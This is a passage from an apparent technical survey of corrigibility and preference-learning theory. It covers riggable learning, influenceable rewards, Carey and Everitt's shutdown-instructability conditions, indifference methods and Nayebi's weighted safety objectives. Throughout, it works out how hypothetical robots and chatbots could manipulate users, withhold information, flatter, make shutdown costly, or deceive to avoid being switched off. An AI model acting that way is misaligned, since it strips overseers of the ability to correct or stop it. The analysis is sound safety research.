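The right-hand side is the average of the robot's possible later beliefs, so the expected later belief equals the present one. The robot can expect to become more certain about whether *H* is true, but it can't expect its belief in *H* to rise. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with witch trials in which judges took both running away and staying as proof of a woman's guilt. If both outcomes would raise the judges' belief in her guilt, their original belief was too low.

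The same holds for estimates. In an example from *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025), an analyst plans two trials to estimate a success rate and assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to zero, one and two successes. The analyst's average estimate would be 1/3 after zero successes, 1/2 after one and 2/3 after two. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 1/2, the same as the analyst's average estimate before the trials.

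In the cultivation example, if the robot asks now, its belief moves from 0.6 to either 1 or 0, for an average of 0.6. If it cultivates her first and knows how that affects her answer, a yes raises its belief only to 0.6/0.96 = 0.625, while a no still lowers it to 0. The average is again 0.6, so cultivation leaves the expected belief unchanged even though it makes her answer nearly useless as evidence.

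The protection fails if the robot interprets a cultivated yes as an ordinary one. In 96 per cent of cases its belief then rises to 1, so its average belief rises from 0.6 to 0.96. It calculates that cultivating is worth 8.6, the same as when her answer set the objective, but the true payoff is 1.4.

This robot needs two inconsistent models of the human, one that correctly predicts how cultivation changes her answers and one that ignores the change when interpreting them. Rohin Shah, quoted in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, describes this as training the robot's "controller" but not its "estimator". A designer can easily do this by fixing a rule for interpreting answers and then training the robot to score well under it. If neither model includes the robot's influence on her answers, the robot has no reason to influence her, but it will still draw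 the wrong conclusion whenever it does so by accident.

Shah argues that the best policy in an assistance game cannot rig its learning, because it maximises expected reward under the original prior. According to the article's reply, a rule such as "start at 50–50 and update on what the programmer says" is entirely riggable, even though it looks like a prior and an update. The two positions are compatible, because Shah's argument applies when the programmer's goal is a fixed fact and the robot interprets her answers by one consistent model. Shah adds that writing down an assistance game doesn't automatically make a system safe.

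One way to enforce consistency is to forbid any action that the robot expects to shift its average belief. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a robot that treats reward as evidence about the true utility function, $u$. (Wireheading means tampering with the source of reward instead of doing the task.) Let $B(r \mid s)$ be the robot's predicted probability of observing reward $r$ in state $s$, and let $C(r \mid s)$ be the probability implied by its beliefs about $u$. The robot may take an action only if the two are equal in every state that could result. Its expected later belief then equals its current one. After observing $r$, the robot multiplies its belief in each $u$ by $C(r \mid s,u)/C(r \mid s)$, where the numerator is the probability of that reward if $u$ is the true function. Averaging over rewards weights each result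 by $B(r \mid s)$, which equals the denominator and cancels it. The numerators sum to 1 over all possible rewards, which leaves the original belief in $u$.

Everitt and Hutter compare a forbidden action to looking in a fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. If the human's answer is treated as the reward, the same rule blocks cultivation, because the robot predicts a yes 96 per cent of the time, whereas its beliefs about her wishes imply 60 per cent. But a robot that didn't foresee cultivation's effect on her answer would predict 60 per cent and pass the check. Everitt and Hutter also leave open how to give a robot beliefs that reliably satisfy the condition.

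In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and describe design principles that together remove the incentive for both.

### A consistent model of the wrong human

A robot can follow the rules of probability and still go wrong because it misunderstands why people act as they do. In *Heroin model*, a robot can force heroin on a human or leave her alone. She will desperately seek more if it forces the drug on her, and mildly avoid the drug if it doesn't. The robot treats her wishes as fixed and assumes she is rational.

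At first, the robot thinks heroin is probably bad for a human and leaves her alone. Then it learns how she would behave if she were forced to take the drug and if she weren't. If she is rational, only one wish on the robot's list fits this behaviour: she strongly wants heroin if someone has forced it on her, and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. The robot concludes that it can satisfy the stronger wish by forcing the drug on her, and it doesn't count this as changing what she wants. More observation can't correct the mistake, because any behaviour is rational under some sufficiently complicated wish.

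A commenter objected that her behaviour doesn't settle what the robot will do. Subtracting 1,000 from the value of everything that follows a forced injection wouldn't change any of her choices, but it would remove the robot's reason to inject her. The result therefore depends on the robot's prior. The article's author accepted the ambiguity and explained that, in the model, a desperate search for heroin had counted as a sign of high reward. The objection makes the failure less certain, but designers would still have to choose a prior that avoids it.

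*How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* concludes that a robot needs a joint prior over what people want and how their wants lead to behaviour. If designers get the link between wants and behaviour wrong, better predictions of what people will do can make the robot act worse.

### When her wishes really change

So far, we have assumed that cultivation changes the human's answer but not what she wants. Suppose it also changes what she wants, so that nine in ten of those who opposed the action come to value it at +5. Cultivating is then worth 6 + 0.36 × 5 − 1 = 6.8 by their later wishes, compared with 6 for asking now, but it is still worth only 1.4 by their original wishes. The robot can know all of this without knowing which figure to maximise.

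Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. At each step, the world is in a state $s_t$ and the human is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. The robot's action $a_t$ can change both, according to $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another. An objective gives the robot an incentive to influence the human if every optimal policy under that objective makes $\theta$ develop differently than it would if the robot did nothing.

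In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one +100. If the system adds up his scores as they occur, converting him gives a higher total than leaving him as he is, provided it has at least three steps. Bob would never have wanted this before his conversion, but would always want it afterward.

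Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose wishes count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The human's at each moment | Rewards changing her if she will be easier to satisfy later |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Rewards changing her and ignores what she wanted before |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Can lock her wishes in, or change her in pursuit of them |
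| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the robot | Can still reward changing her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, with influence forbidden | Often allows little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Can reward influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose them, and pursuing them can still change her |
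| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

The first four objectives can all reward changing the person, and so can the myopic and privileged ones. This is least obvious for the initial objective. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A robot that serves his initial wishes pushes him to become a poet. This changes his wishes, but the robot keeps him in that life while he is miserable.

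Shortening the robot's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases with two possible cognitive states, real-time reward favours changing the person if the horizon is long enough and the changed state yields more reward per step in the long run. A short horizon removes that incentive but makes the robot ignore delayed harm. A recommender that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a reaction today but makes users distrust its suggestions later.

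ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have ranks it at least as high as doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one reward function without making it worse for another. It rules out cultivating a human known to oppose the action, because her original wishes rank that below leaving her alone. It also rules out converting Bob. But a person's possible selves disagree about a great deal, and the robot can do nothing if every action it might take has at least one self who objects to it.

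Carroll and colleagues match the real-time objective to recommenders trained on clicks, and the final objective to chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers. The second match could help explain why chatbots flatter users, though both rest on simplifying assumptions. They also assume that designers know how people's wishes change, and their model can't directly express a wish about being changed, such as not wanting to be talked into things.

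### Which changes should count

Some recent formal work still does not model the assistant's influence on the human's preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues draw the goal once, at the start of the game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* allows the human's preferences to vary from round to round but fixes the whole sequence before play begins. The resulting assistant is robust to a human who changes her mind, but the model does not cover cases where the assistant causes the change.

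Influence on what people say can also be deliberate and useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a system learns a reward function from people's choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes influencing how people express their preferences so that their choices fit the model the system uses to interpret them. The true reward function stays fixed, so the influence is meant to make people's answers better evidence about it, whereas the cultivating robot makes them worse evidence.

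If the human's wishes can change, the robot has no fixed target to learn. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* compares heroin with strawberries. Suppose a human feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people would let a robot argue her into trying one, and nobody would let it force heroin on her, although in both cases she ends up wanting what she first refused. A robot that prevented every change of taste would also be unacceptable. The article argues that a robot can tell these cases apart only if its designers build in human judgements about the difference between arguing and forcing.

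*Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats such judgements as unavoidable and alignment as the control of changing preferences. Designers would have to state which changes count as improvements, and measure the long-term influence of a system's interface and of the way it asks for feedback. The requirements would grow with the system's influence, so there would be fewer for a tool that people use briefly than for an assistant that remembers them for years. This is more permissive than ParetoUD, but it gives whoever defines the acceptable changes considerable power over users.

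*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole populations, where values also shift between generations and after sudden changes in circumstances. It examines how the strength of a system's alignment interacts with those shifts, and with how people are connected and how they differ. In a population, it is harder to establish what people would have wanted without the system, because someone who never uses it may still pick up new wishes from people who do.

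## A chatbot that could talk its user out of leaving

A chatbot can keep a person from ending a conversation in two ways. It may talk her out of asking it to stop, or it may carry on after she asks, for instance by opening a new chat window. A chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend with it has a reason to do both. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use this example to work out how a robot must behave for its human to be safe, whatever the robot's objective is. They then check which ways of designing that objective would produce such behaviour.

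### A request between two decisions

The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user (*M* = 1) or not (*M* = 0). She then asks it to continue (*H* = 1) or stop (*H* = 0), and it chooses whether to continue (*O* = 1) or stop (*O* = 0). What she really wants is *L*, which is 1 if she would benefit from more conversation and 0 if she would be better off leaving, with even odds. *S* records whether the chatbot is still running, and *U* is her payoff:

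$$H = M \oplus L, \qquad S = O, \qquad U = S(2L - 1).$$

The symbol ⊕ means that her request matches her wishes if *M* is 0 and reverses them if *M* is 1. A conversation she wants is worth +1 to her, one she doesn't want is worth −1, and stopping is worth 0.

Carey and Everitt draw this as a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow means one variable directly affects another. Arrows run from *M* and *L* to *H*, from *H* to *O*, from *O* to *S*, and from *S* and *L* to *U*. The chatbot sees her request but not her wishes, and manipulation can affect her payoff only by changing her request.

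| Chatbot's policy | Payoff if she wants to leave | Payoff if she wants to stay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | 0 | +1 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate and obey | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Respect and invert | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Manipulate and invert | 0 | +1 | 1/2 |
| Continue regardless | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A chatbot whose only objective is talking time follows the last policy. Manipulation doesn't help the chatbot in this example, because manipulation reverses every user's request and would drive away as many users as it kept.

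The policy "manipulate and invert" does as well as "respect and obey" if the manipulation always works. The chatbot gets the user to ask for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks, so she gets what she wanted. But if a fraction *r* of users are immune to the manipulation, the average falls to 1/2 − *r*, while "respect and obey" still averages 1/2.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

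The general model has the same steps. The robot makes a decision, the human makes a request, the robot makes another decision, and the robot either shuts down or doesn't. The human may choose her request by any rule, so the model isn't limited to rational or noisily rational people. Shutdown is separate from the robot's decision to obey because the robot may have made itself impossible to stop, for example by creating other systems that carry on its work. *S* = 0 means that the robot and all such systems have stopped.

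Carey and Everitt set three conditions on the robot's policy, π.

- The robot is obedient if it always shuts down when told to: $P^\pi(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$. The notation do(*H* = 0) means that the request is set to "stop" from outside, whatever she would have said. The robot must therefore obey even orders that she would never give in practice.
- The robot ensures vigilance if the human is certain to be vigilant, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever, on what she knows, letting the robot continue is worse than stopping it. If *k* stands for what she knows and $U_{S=0}$ for her payoff if the robot is shut down, this requires that

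$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U \mid k] < \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0} \mid k] \;\Rightarrow\; H = 0.$$

- The robot is cautious if shutting it down would not leave her worse off than zero on average: $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$. Zero is whatever level of payoff counts as neutral.

A robot that meets all three is shutdown instructable. Carey and Everitt prove that its human's expected payoff is then never negative.

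1. Sort the situations the human might face by what she knows. In group A, she should expect the robot's policy to leave her worse off than shutdown would. In group B, she should expect it to do at least as well as shutdown.
2. In group A, a vigilant human asks for shutdown, and an obedient robot complies. Her payoff is then exactly what shutdown gives her. (This contradicts the description of group A, so for such a robot the group is in fact empty.)
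3. In group B, her expected payoff is at least what shutdown would give her, by definition.
4. Averaging over all situations gives $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}]$.
5. Caution makes the right-hand side at least zero.

The proof doesn't rely on the robot's objective, so the robot needn't share the human's payoff, be uncertain about it, or maximise anything. In principle, someone could test the conditions by watching what the robot does, without access to its internal workings. But a robot may meet them with one human and not with another, because vigilance depends on both the robot and the human.

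The guarantee is also modest. A human who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant, and with an obedient, cautious robot she may get zero. In the chatbot example, she would give up the 1/2 she could have had.

### A robot that is costly to switch off

Obedience and vigilance guarantee only that the human does at least as well as she would by shutting the robot down. A robot can satisfy both by making shutdown terrible. Suppose it takes over an electricity network and runs it badly. Leaving the robot on is worth −20 to the people who depend on the network, while switching it off would cause a blackout worth −100. A vigilant human who knows this leaves the robot on. The robot would obey her if she asked it to stop, and it needn't deceive her, but she still ends up 20 worse off than if it had never touched the network. Caution rules this out because it prohibits the robot from creating a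 situation where shutdown is worth −100.

However, the condition applies to the average. If the robot's early work leaves the human 10 better off after shutdown in 19 cases out of 20 and 100 worse off in the twentieth, the robot still meets the condition, because the average is a gain of 4.5. Ensuring that the human can switch the robot off safely in every case would require a stricter condition.

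### Manipulation that passes the test

Obedience covers most of what Soares and colleagues asked of a corrigible system. Because *S* = 0 requires everything the robot has created to stop, the robot has to keep its shutdown mechanism working and make sure any systems it builds will stop too. Soares and colleagues' ban on manipulation is harder to capture. Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious robot that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information.

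They are right about lies that matter to the decision. The definition of vigilance uses the payoff she should expect given the robot's actual policy. If false reassurance makes her keep a robot she should expect to do harm, she isn't vigilant and the robot fails.

The robot can still avoid shutdown by withholding information, because vigilance depends on what the human knows, and the robot may control that. In the running example, an informed human stops the bad actions and averages 6. If the robot blanks her screen, she expects 2 from letting it continue, so a vigilant human may allow everything. If she does, she averages 2, and the robot avoids every shutdown while meeting all three conditions. The guarantee holds because 2 isn't negative, but she averages 4 less than she would if informed.

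Carey and Everitt accept that the conditions allow some other kinds of manipulation. A robot could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure adds 100 in value and the manipulation subtracts 30, a fully informed human who can only continue or stop will let the robot continue. She would prefer the cure without the manipulation, but the conditions don't include that comparison. The robot could also influence her mood, her preferences, or her instructions about anything except shutdown, and it could even manipulate her into being vigilant.

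Another difference is that Soares and colleagues forbid *attempts* to manipulate, whereas these conditions concern the robot's actions and their effects. A robot that tries to manipulate someone and fails can therefore pass. Ruling out failed attempts would require a formal definition of intent, and the test would then probably need access to the robot's internal workings.

### Doing what she wants without doing what she says

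Having a human supervise every decision is often impractical, so Carey and Everitt also consider robots that shut down when they should without relying on her to ask. A robot is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever, given what she knows, its policy would otherwise leave her worse off than shutdown. Shutdown alignment and caution together also guarantee a non-negative expected payoff, by nearly the same proof. Every shutdown-instructable robot is shutdown aligned, but the converse is false. The chatbot that manipulates and inverts is shutdown aligned because it always stops for users who want to leave, but it isn't shutdown instructable because it does so by disobeying them.

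In some circumstances, the robot can be shutdown aligned only by following her request. Suppose the robot is cautious, controls its own shutdown and doesn't always shut down. Suppose also that whenever she asks for shutdown, or isn't vigilant, it can't rule out that shutdown is the better option. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned robot must then leave her vigilant and obey every shutdown request she actually makes. As in the off-switch game, the robot has reason to obey her because it is uncertain. The result doesn't apply to the chatbot that inverts her request, because that chatbot can work out her wishes from the reversed request.

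One way to tell the two kinds of control apart is to ask what would happen if the human changed her mind. Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that we should want corrigible systems because they are non-obstructive. A robot is non-obstructive for a set of alternative values if the human would do at least as well with the robot as by shutting it down, whichever of those values she held, with her requests changing to match. Carey and Everitt prove that a robot is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every such change in values that leaves her as vigilant as before.

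The argument that nothing weaker is enough uses a robot that would disobey in some situation, however unlikely, and a human who gives the order in exactly that situation and for whom disobedience is a disaster. Because the disaster can be as large as needed, it outweighs everything else the robot does for her. The same argument applies to a lapse in vigilance.

The inverting chatbot fails this test. If its user came to care only about being obeyed, it would disobey her every time and give her −1, while shutdown would give her 0. The robot that makes itself indispensable passes because non-obstruction only compares the robot with shutdown, so caution is still needed as a separate requirement.

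### Paying the robot to stop

The conditions describe good behaviour but don't give a robot any reason to behave that way. Designers could try to give it one by changing its payoff when someone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues study a robot that takes an action, sees whether its programmers press the button, and then acts again. It pursues its normal goal, $U_N$, if nobody presses the button and a shutdown goal, $U_S$, if somebody does.

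They examine manipulative actions that make the robot do worse by its normal goal but change the chance that its programmers press the shutdown button. They say this isn't a definition of manipulation. A robot that spends extra effort making its subsystems safe may reassure its programmers and so make them less likely to press the button, but it hasn't manipulated anyone. And some manipulation doesn't make the robot do any worse by its normal goal.

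Suppose a chatbot values a continued conversation at 10, and the user will leave with probability 0.4. A sales pitch would lower the value of the conversation to 9 but cut her chance of leaving to 0.1. An insult would also lower it to 9 but raise her chance of leaving to 0.7. If the chatbot receives a reward *c* whenever she leaves, its options are worth:

- 6 + 0.4*c* if it does neither
- 8.1 + 0.1*c* with the pitch
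- 2.7 + 0.7*c* with the insult

If the reward for shutdown, *c*, is below 7, the chatbot does better by making the pitch to keep people from leaving than by doing neither, and if *c* is above 11, it does better by insulting them to drive them away. Soares and colleagues warn that a capable robot given too large a reward might do deliberate harm to get its programmers to press the button. The safe range shrinks as manipulation becomes easier. If the pitch and the insult each lower the value of the conversation by only 0.1, *c* has to lie between 9.7 and 10.1 for the chatbot to do neither.

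A fixed reward of 10 would work here, but only until the robot's prospects changed. A robot that won the lottery would suddenly have more to lose from shutdown. Utility indifference, a method that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, therefore recalculates the compensation for each action. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the robot receives $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + f(a_1)$ if somebody does. Here $a_1$ is its first action and

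$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

The first term pays the robot what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second removes whatever it expects to gain from the shutdown goal. If an action leads to a press with probability *p*, and *v* and *s* are the two expected values in the formula, the action is worth

$$(1-p)\,v + p\,(s + v - s) = v.$$

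The chatbot's expected value no longer depends on the probability of a press. The pitch and the insult are now worth 9 each, and doing neither is worth 10, so the chatbot doesn't try to influence the user's decision. After a press, it still pursues the shutdown goal, because the compensation depends only on its first action, not its second.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a family of such methods in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. One aim of these methods is to make rewards depend on an event without giving the robot a motive to change the event's probability, the motive behind riggable learning. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the methods work even if nobody fully understands what the robot's reward implies.

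The details of the compensation matter, though. In 2017, Carey tried a naive version that gives the robot whatever reward it expects once it has reached the point where somebody could press the button. This removes the robot's incentive to resist a press at that point, but not its incentive to avoid getting there. The robot therefore allowed shutdown only if a route around the button happened to be slightly worse for it.

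### Indifferent to how often, but not to when

Until the button is pressed, the robot Soares and colleagues describe acts as if it were certain that nobody will press it. It will therefore not give up any of its normal payoff to make sure that shutdown works. Suppose it writes software for heavy building machinery and could add a command that halts the machines safely. If adding the command lowers its normal payoff by even 0.01, it leaves the command out, however much damage the machines would do after a press. The shutdown goal penalises that damage, but the compensation rises by the same amount and cancels the penalty.

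The robot can also gain by choosing when a press happens. In one example, it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected payoff is 5 if it only watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected payoff without a press is 10. The compensation for a press is also 10, so the robot builds the arm and gets 10 either way.

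Similarly, if half of a chatbot's conversations go well by its own measure, it could insult the users in the other half until they left, and receive full compensation each time. A robot might also try to change programmers who would otherwise shut it down just when things were going well for it. Utility indifference removes the reason to change how often the button is pressed overall, but it leaves a reason to influence which situations lead to a press.

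Soares and colleagues suggested that a different kind of reasoning about the button might solve this problem. Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, from 2016, takes that approach. The robot evaluates each plan twice, as if someone outside had set the request to "continue" and then as if someone outside had set it to "stop":

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}^\pi[R_N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^\pi[R_S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)].$$

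$R_N$ is the robot's normal reward, and $R_S$ penalises it for still running after a request to stop. Setting the request from outside doesn't change how the coin lands, so the robot expects 5 with or without the arm and has no reason to build it. It does have a reason to install the safe-halt command, because $R_S$ counts what would happen after a request to stop. If leaving the command out would save 0.01 in $R_N$ but bring a penalty of 1,000 in $R_S$, the robot does better by installing it.

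### Flattery that works by accident

In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a robot has an instrumental control incentive over something if it can raise its payoff by influencing that thing. Both indifference methods remove this incentive over the human's request. But neither gives the robot a reason to keep her well informed, or to avoid influencing her as a side effect of something else.

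Carey and Everitt give an example in which this side effect does harm. Half of a chatbot's users want it to stop. If it manipulates its users, half of those who want it to stop don't say so. Manipulation also earns the chatbot a small reward directly, as flattery might if its developers rewarded friendly messages. A chatbot that uses either method manipulates its users, however small the reward, because it gains the reward and gives no weight to whether their requests remain accurate. It then obeys every request it receives.

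Suppose continuing is worth +1 to users who want to stay and −3 to those who want to stop. Without flattery, they average 1/2. With it, a quarter of all users stay when they want to leave, and the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 - \tfrac{1}{4} \times 3 = -\tfrac{1}{4},$$

so they would have been better off if the chatbot had shut down every time. (The payoffs printed in the paper are different and don't produce its stated average of −1/4. These do.)

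Carey and Everitt also prove positive results for the two methods. Causal indifference produces a shutdown-instructable robot if some obedient policy exists and if indifference is enough to make the robot cautious and keep the human vigilant. The result for utility indifference also requires that every possible first action leave the robot able to obey, that both requests always be possible, and that shutdown always be safe on average, and it covers only orders the human actually gives. The flattering chatbot violates the assumption about vigilance that both results share.

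### An assistance game with a distorted request

An assistance-game robot seems to have a better reason to avoid such flattery, because it shares the human's payoff, which is usually lower when the human asks for the wrong thing. But the robot may think it can correct for the distortion.

In Carey and Everitt's example, the human wants task 1, task 2 or shutdown, each with probability 1/3. Doing the task she wants is worth +1, doing the wrong task or any task when she wants shutdown is worth −1, and shutting down is worth 0. If the robot leaves her alone and does what she asks, she averages 2/3. The robot can also take an action that slightly increases her payoff from whatever task it does but changes what she asks for. She then asks for task 2 when she wants task 1, shutdown when she wants task 2, and task 1 when she wants shutdown. A robot that knows this can work out what she wants from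 what she asks for.

Suppose the benefit is 0.1. (The paper uses 1, which doesn't fit its stated results.) If the robot is right about the direction of the shift, she averages 0.73. If her requests shift the other way, its correction makes every choice wrong and she averages −0.6. A robot that leaves her alone and obeys gets 2/3 whichever way the shift would have gone. The robot should therefore manipulate her and correct for the shift if it is more than 95 per cent sure of the direction. If it is that sure but wrong, it will disobey her literal request and leave her worse off than shutdown would, even though it is trying to maximise her payoff.

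Carey and Everitt find conditions under which an assistance-game robot is shutdown aligned. The robot must end up knowing the human's preferences, see everything relevant that she sees, and control its own shutdown. She must also never ask for shutdown when continuing would be better. These conditions are demanding for a robot that she is supposed to be able to correct when it has misunderstood her.

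### Requiring the conditions directly

Since none of these methods reliably produces a shutdown-instructable robot, Carey and Everitt propose treating the three conditions as constraints. The robot may pursue any reward, but only through policies that are obedient and cautious and that ensure vigilance. If at least one such policy exists, the resulting robot is shutdown instructable by definition.

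The difficulty is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true payoff. To check whether she should have asked for shutdown, the robot has to know how good or bad its actions are for her. If designers could tell it that, they could have it maximise her payoff, and her instructions would matter much less. They want a corrigible robot because they expect to make mistakes about her payoff, and those mistakes would also affect these two constraints. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as appealing because it is a more "universally neutral" target than the whole of human values, but only obedience is neutral in that way.

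Carey and Everitt suggest several partial substitutes. To help the human stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate the robot's plan in front of her, or developers could train the robot to explain the consequences of its plans and detect lies with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. To encourage caution, developers could penalise actions with large or irreversible effects, which doesn't require knowing exactly what she values. But the guarantee holds only if the human is certain to be vigilant, and Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short. If a bad action in the running example loses 1,000 instead of 10, and the human misses a fraction *m* of the bad ones, her average payoff is 6 − 400*m*, which is negative once she misses more than 1.5 per cent.

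Obedience doesn't depend on the human's values, but someone has to define shutdown. Switching off a robot that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and it achieves little if the robot has passed its work to other systems. Carey and Everitt want shutdown to mean that the robot stops influencing the world and hands control back responsibly, which is much harder to specify than cutting the power.

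Constraints also leave the robot's original motive in place, which is why Soares and colleagues object to penalties for deception. A robot that gains from misleading its programmers will look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread with a cooling element that competes with the heater. They would rather build a system that never has the motive. Another possible response is to rank deference and honesty above the task.

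The folder-clearing robot from an earlier section illustrates the objection. It can choose how thoroughly to scan for drafts, and it wrongly thinks the owner doesn't care about them. Suppose its designers add a correct test for vigilance but don't fix this mistake. The test rules out the scan that never finds drafts, because the owner would then approve clearances that lose 4 on average. It allows the partial scan, after which a clearance she approves is worth exactly zero to her on average. The robot therefore chooses the partial scan over the complete one. She approves 60 per cent of its requests instead of 30, and her average payoff falls from 3 to 0, the lowest the guarantee permits.

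## Ranking honesty and deference above the task

Designers could make honesty and deference objectives in their own right, instead of constraining a robot whose only objective is the task. They would rank both so high that nothing in the task could outweigh them. A robot with these objectives would defer even when it was certain of the human's goal.

### Five objectives and their weights

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the robot's single payoff with a weighted sum of five scores. The weights below are invented to suit a task worth between −10 and +10, where any side effect scores −1.

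| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 43 |
| Keeping the switch usable | Minus any change in the predicted chance that the switch works | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence the robot utters is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of side measures | 21 |
| Task | The ordinary payoff | 1 |

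Three inequalities keep the objectives in order. Let $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ be the weights, $B$ the largest possible size of the task payoff, and $c$ the smallest penalty that any side effect can bring. Then

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5.$$

The first inequality makes the worst result of waiting better than the best result of not waiting. In the example, a robot that waits but lies, does damage and fails at the task scores 43 − 22 − 21 − 10 = −10. A robot that acts at once, tells the truth, does no damage and succeeds completely scores −43 + 22 + 10 = −11. The other two inequalities protect truthfulness and low impact in the same way. If the smallest penalty for a side effect were 0.1 instead of 1, low impact would need a weight above 200, and the objectives above it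 would need even larger weights.

Theorem 1 applies this to the partially observable off-switch game, but lets the robot send a message before the human answers. According to the theorem, every optimal robot waits, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages, minimizes side effects, and pursues the task only within those limits. It waits regardless of what each player can see or how often the human errs, so the reversals that Garber and colleagues found can't occur.

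Always waiting would make the kitchen robot waste time asking about every plate, because that time counts only as part of the task, which ranks below deference. In the file deletion game, always waiting is best only if the robot also tells the human which code it wrote. So the design works well only if the robot tells her what she needs to know.

### True sentences that mislead

A message counts as true if it is consistent with the state of the world and the robot's observations. Silence also counts as true. When several true messages tie on the higher objectives, the robot sends the one with the highest expected task payoff, given how the human will respond. If its task objective is wrong, it therefore has a motive to steer the human by choosing which truths to tell, like the prosecutor who chose what evidence to show the judge.

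The folder-clearing robot from the earlier example wrongly thinks the owner doesn't care about drafts. Suppose the sentence "nobody has opened these folders for two years" is true of all folders without drafts and of three sevenths of those with drafts. If the robot says this whenever it is true and otherwise stays silent, its truthfulness score is perfect, but the sentence has the same effect as the partial scan, and the owner's average payoff again falls from 3 to 0.

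Nayebi concedes in the 2025 version that a true message can leave out crucial information, and relies on the low-impact objective to limit the harm. The February 2026 version says that this objective blocks statements that are "truthful but misleading toward irreversible outcomes". Whether it blocks them depends on the side measures. If none of them records whether files can be recovered, the objective doesn't block the sentence about unopened folders. If one does, clearing the folders scores −1 for low impact, which outweighs anything the task could gain. The robot then has a reason to choose the true sentence, or the silence, that is most likely to make her refuse, even when the folders hold only rubbish. The measures that concern the switch don't prevent this, because they record whether somebody *could* press it, and she still could after the robot talks her out of it.

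The weights prevent violations that are sure to happen more reliably than ones that are only possible. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that an action is good, and the human will approve it only if the robot tells her without qualification that it is good. Saying so raises the expected task payoff from 0 to 8. The claim has a 10 per cent chance of being false, which lowers the expected truthfulness score by 0.2, or 4.4 after weighting. Because 4.4 is less than 8, the robot makes the claim, even though the weights satisfy all three inequalities. Theorem 1's guarantee that every message will be true therefore holds for reports of what the robot has observed, but not for claims about facts it can't observe. A weight above 40 would prevent this claim, but if the robot were 99 per cent sure, the weight would have to exceed 490.

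### Learned scores and repeated rounds

Designers would have to train a system to estimate these scores, and the estimates would contain errors. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure (acting without approval, lying or causing a side effect) is at most the size of the errors multiplied by a constant that shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the error in every possible situation. An honesty score that is accurate on average but badly wrong in a few cases doesn't meet that condition, and a robot that maximises the score has reason to look for those cases.

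Repeated rounds cause a further problem, because the weights rank the objectives only within a round. With the weights in the table, a lie loses 44. A round in which the robot waits and tells the truth scores 43 + 22 = 65, not counting the task. If scoring stops at shutdown and the next round counts for 90 per cent of this one, a lie that keeps the robot on for one more such round gains 58.5, which is more than it loses. The deference objective then gives the robot a reason to deceive the human into leaving it on.

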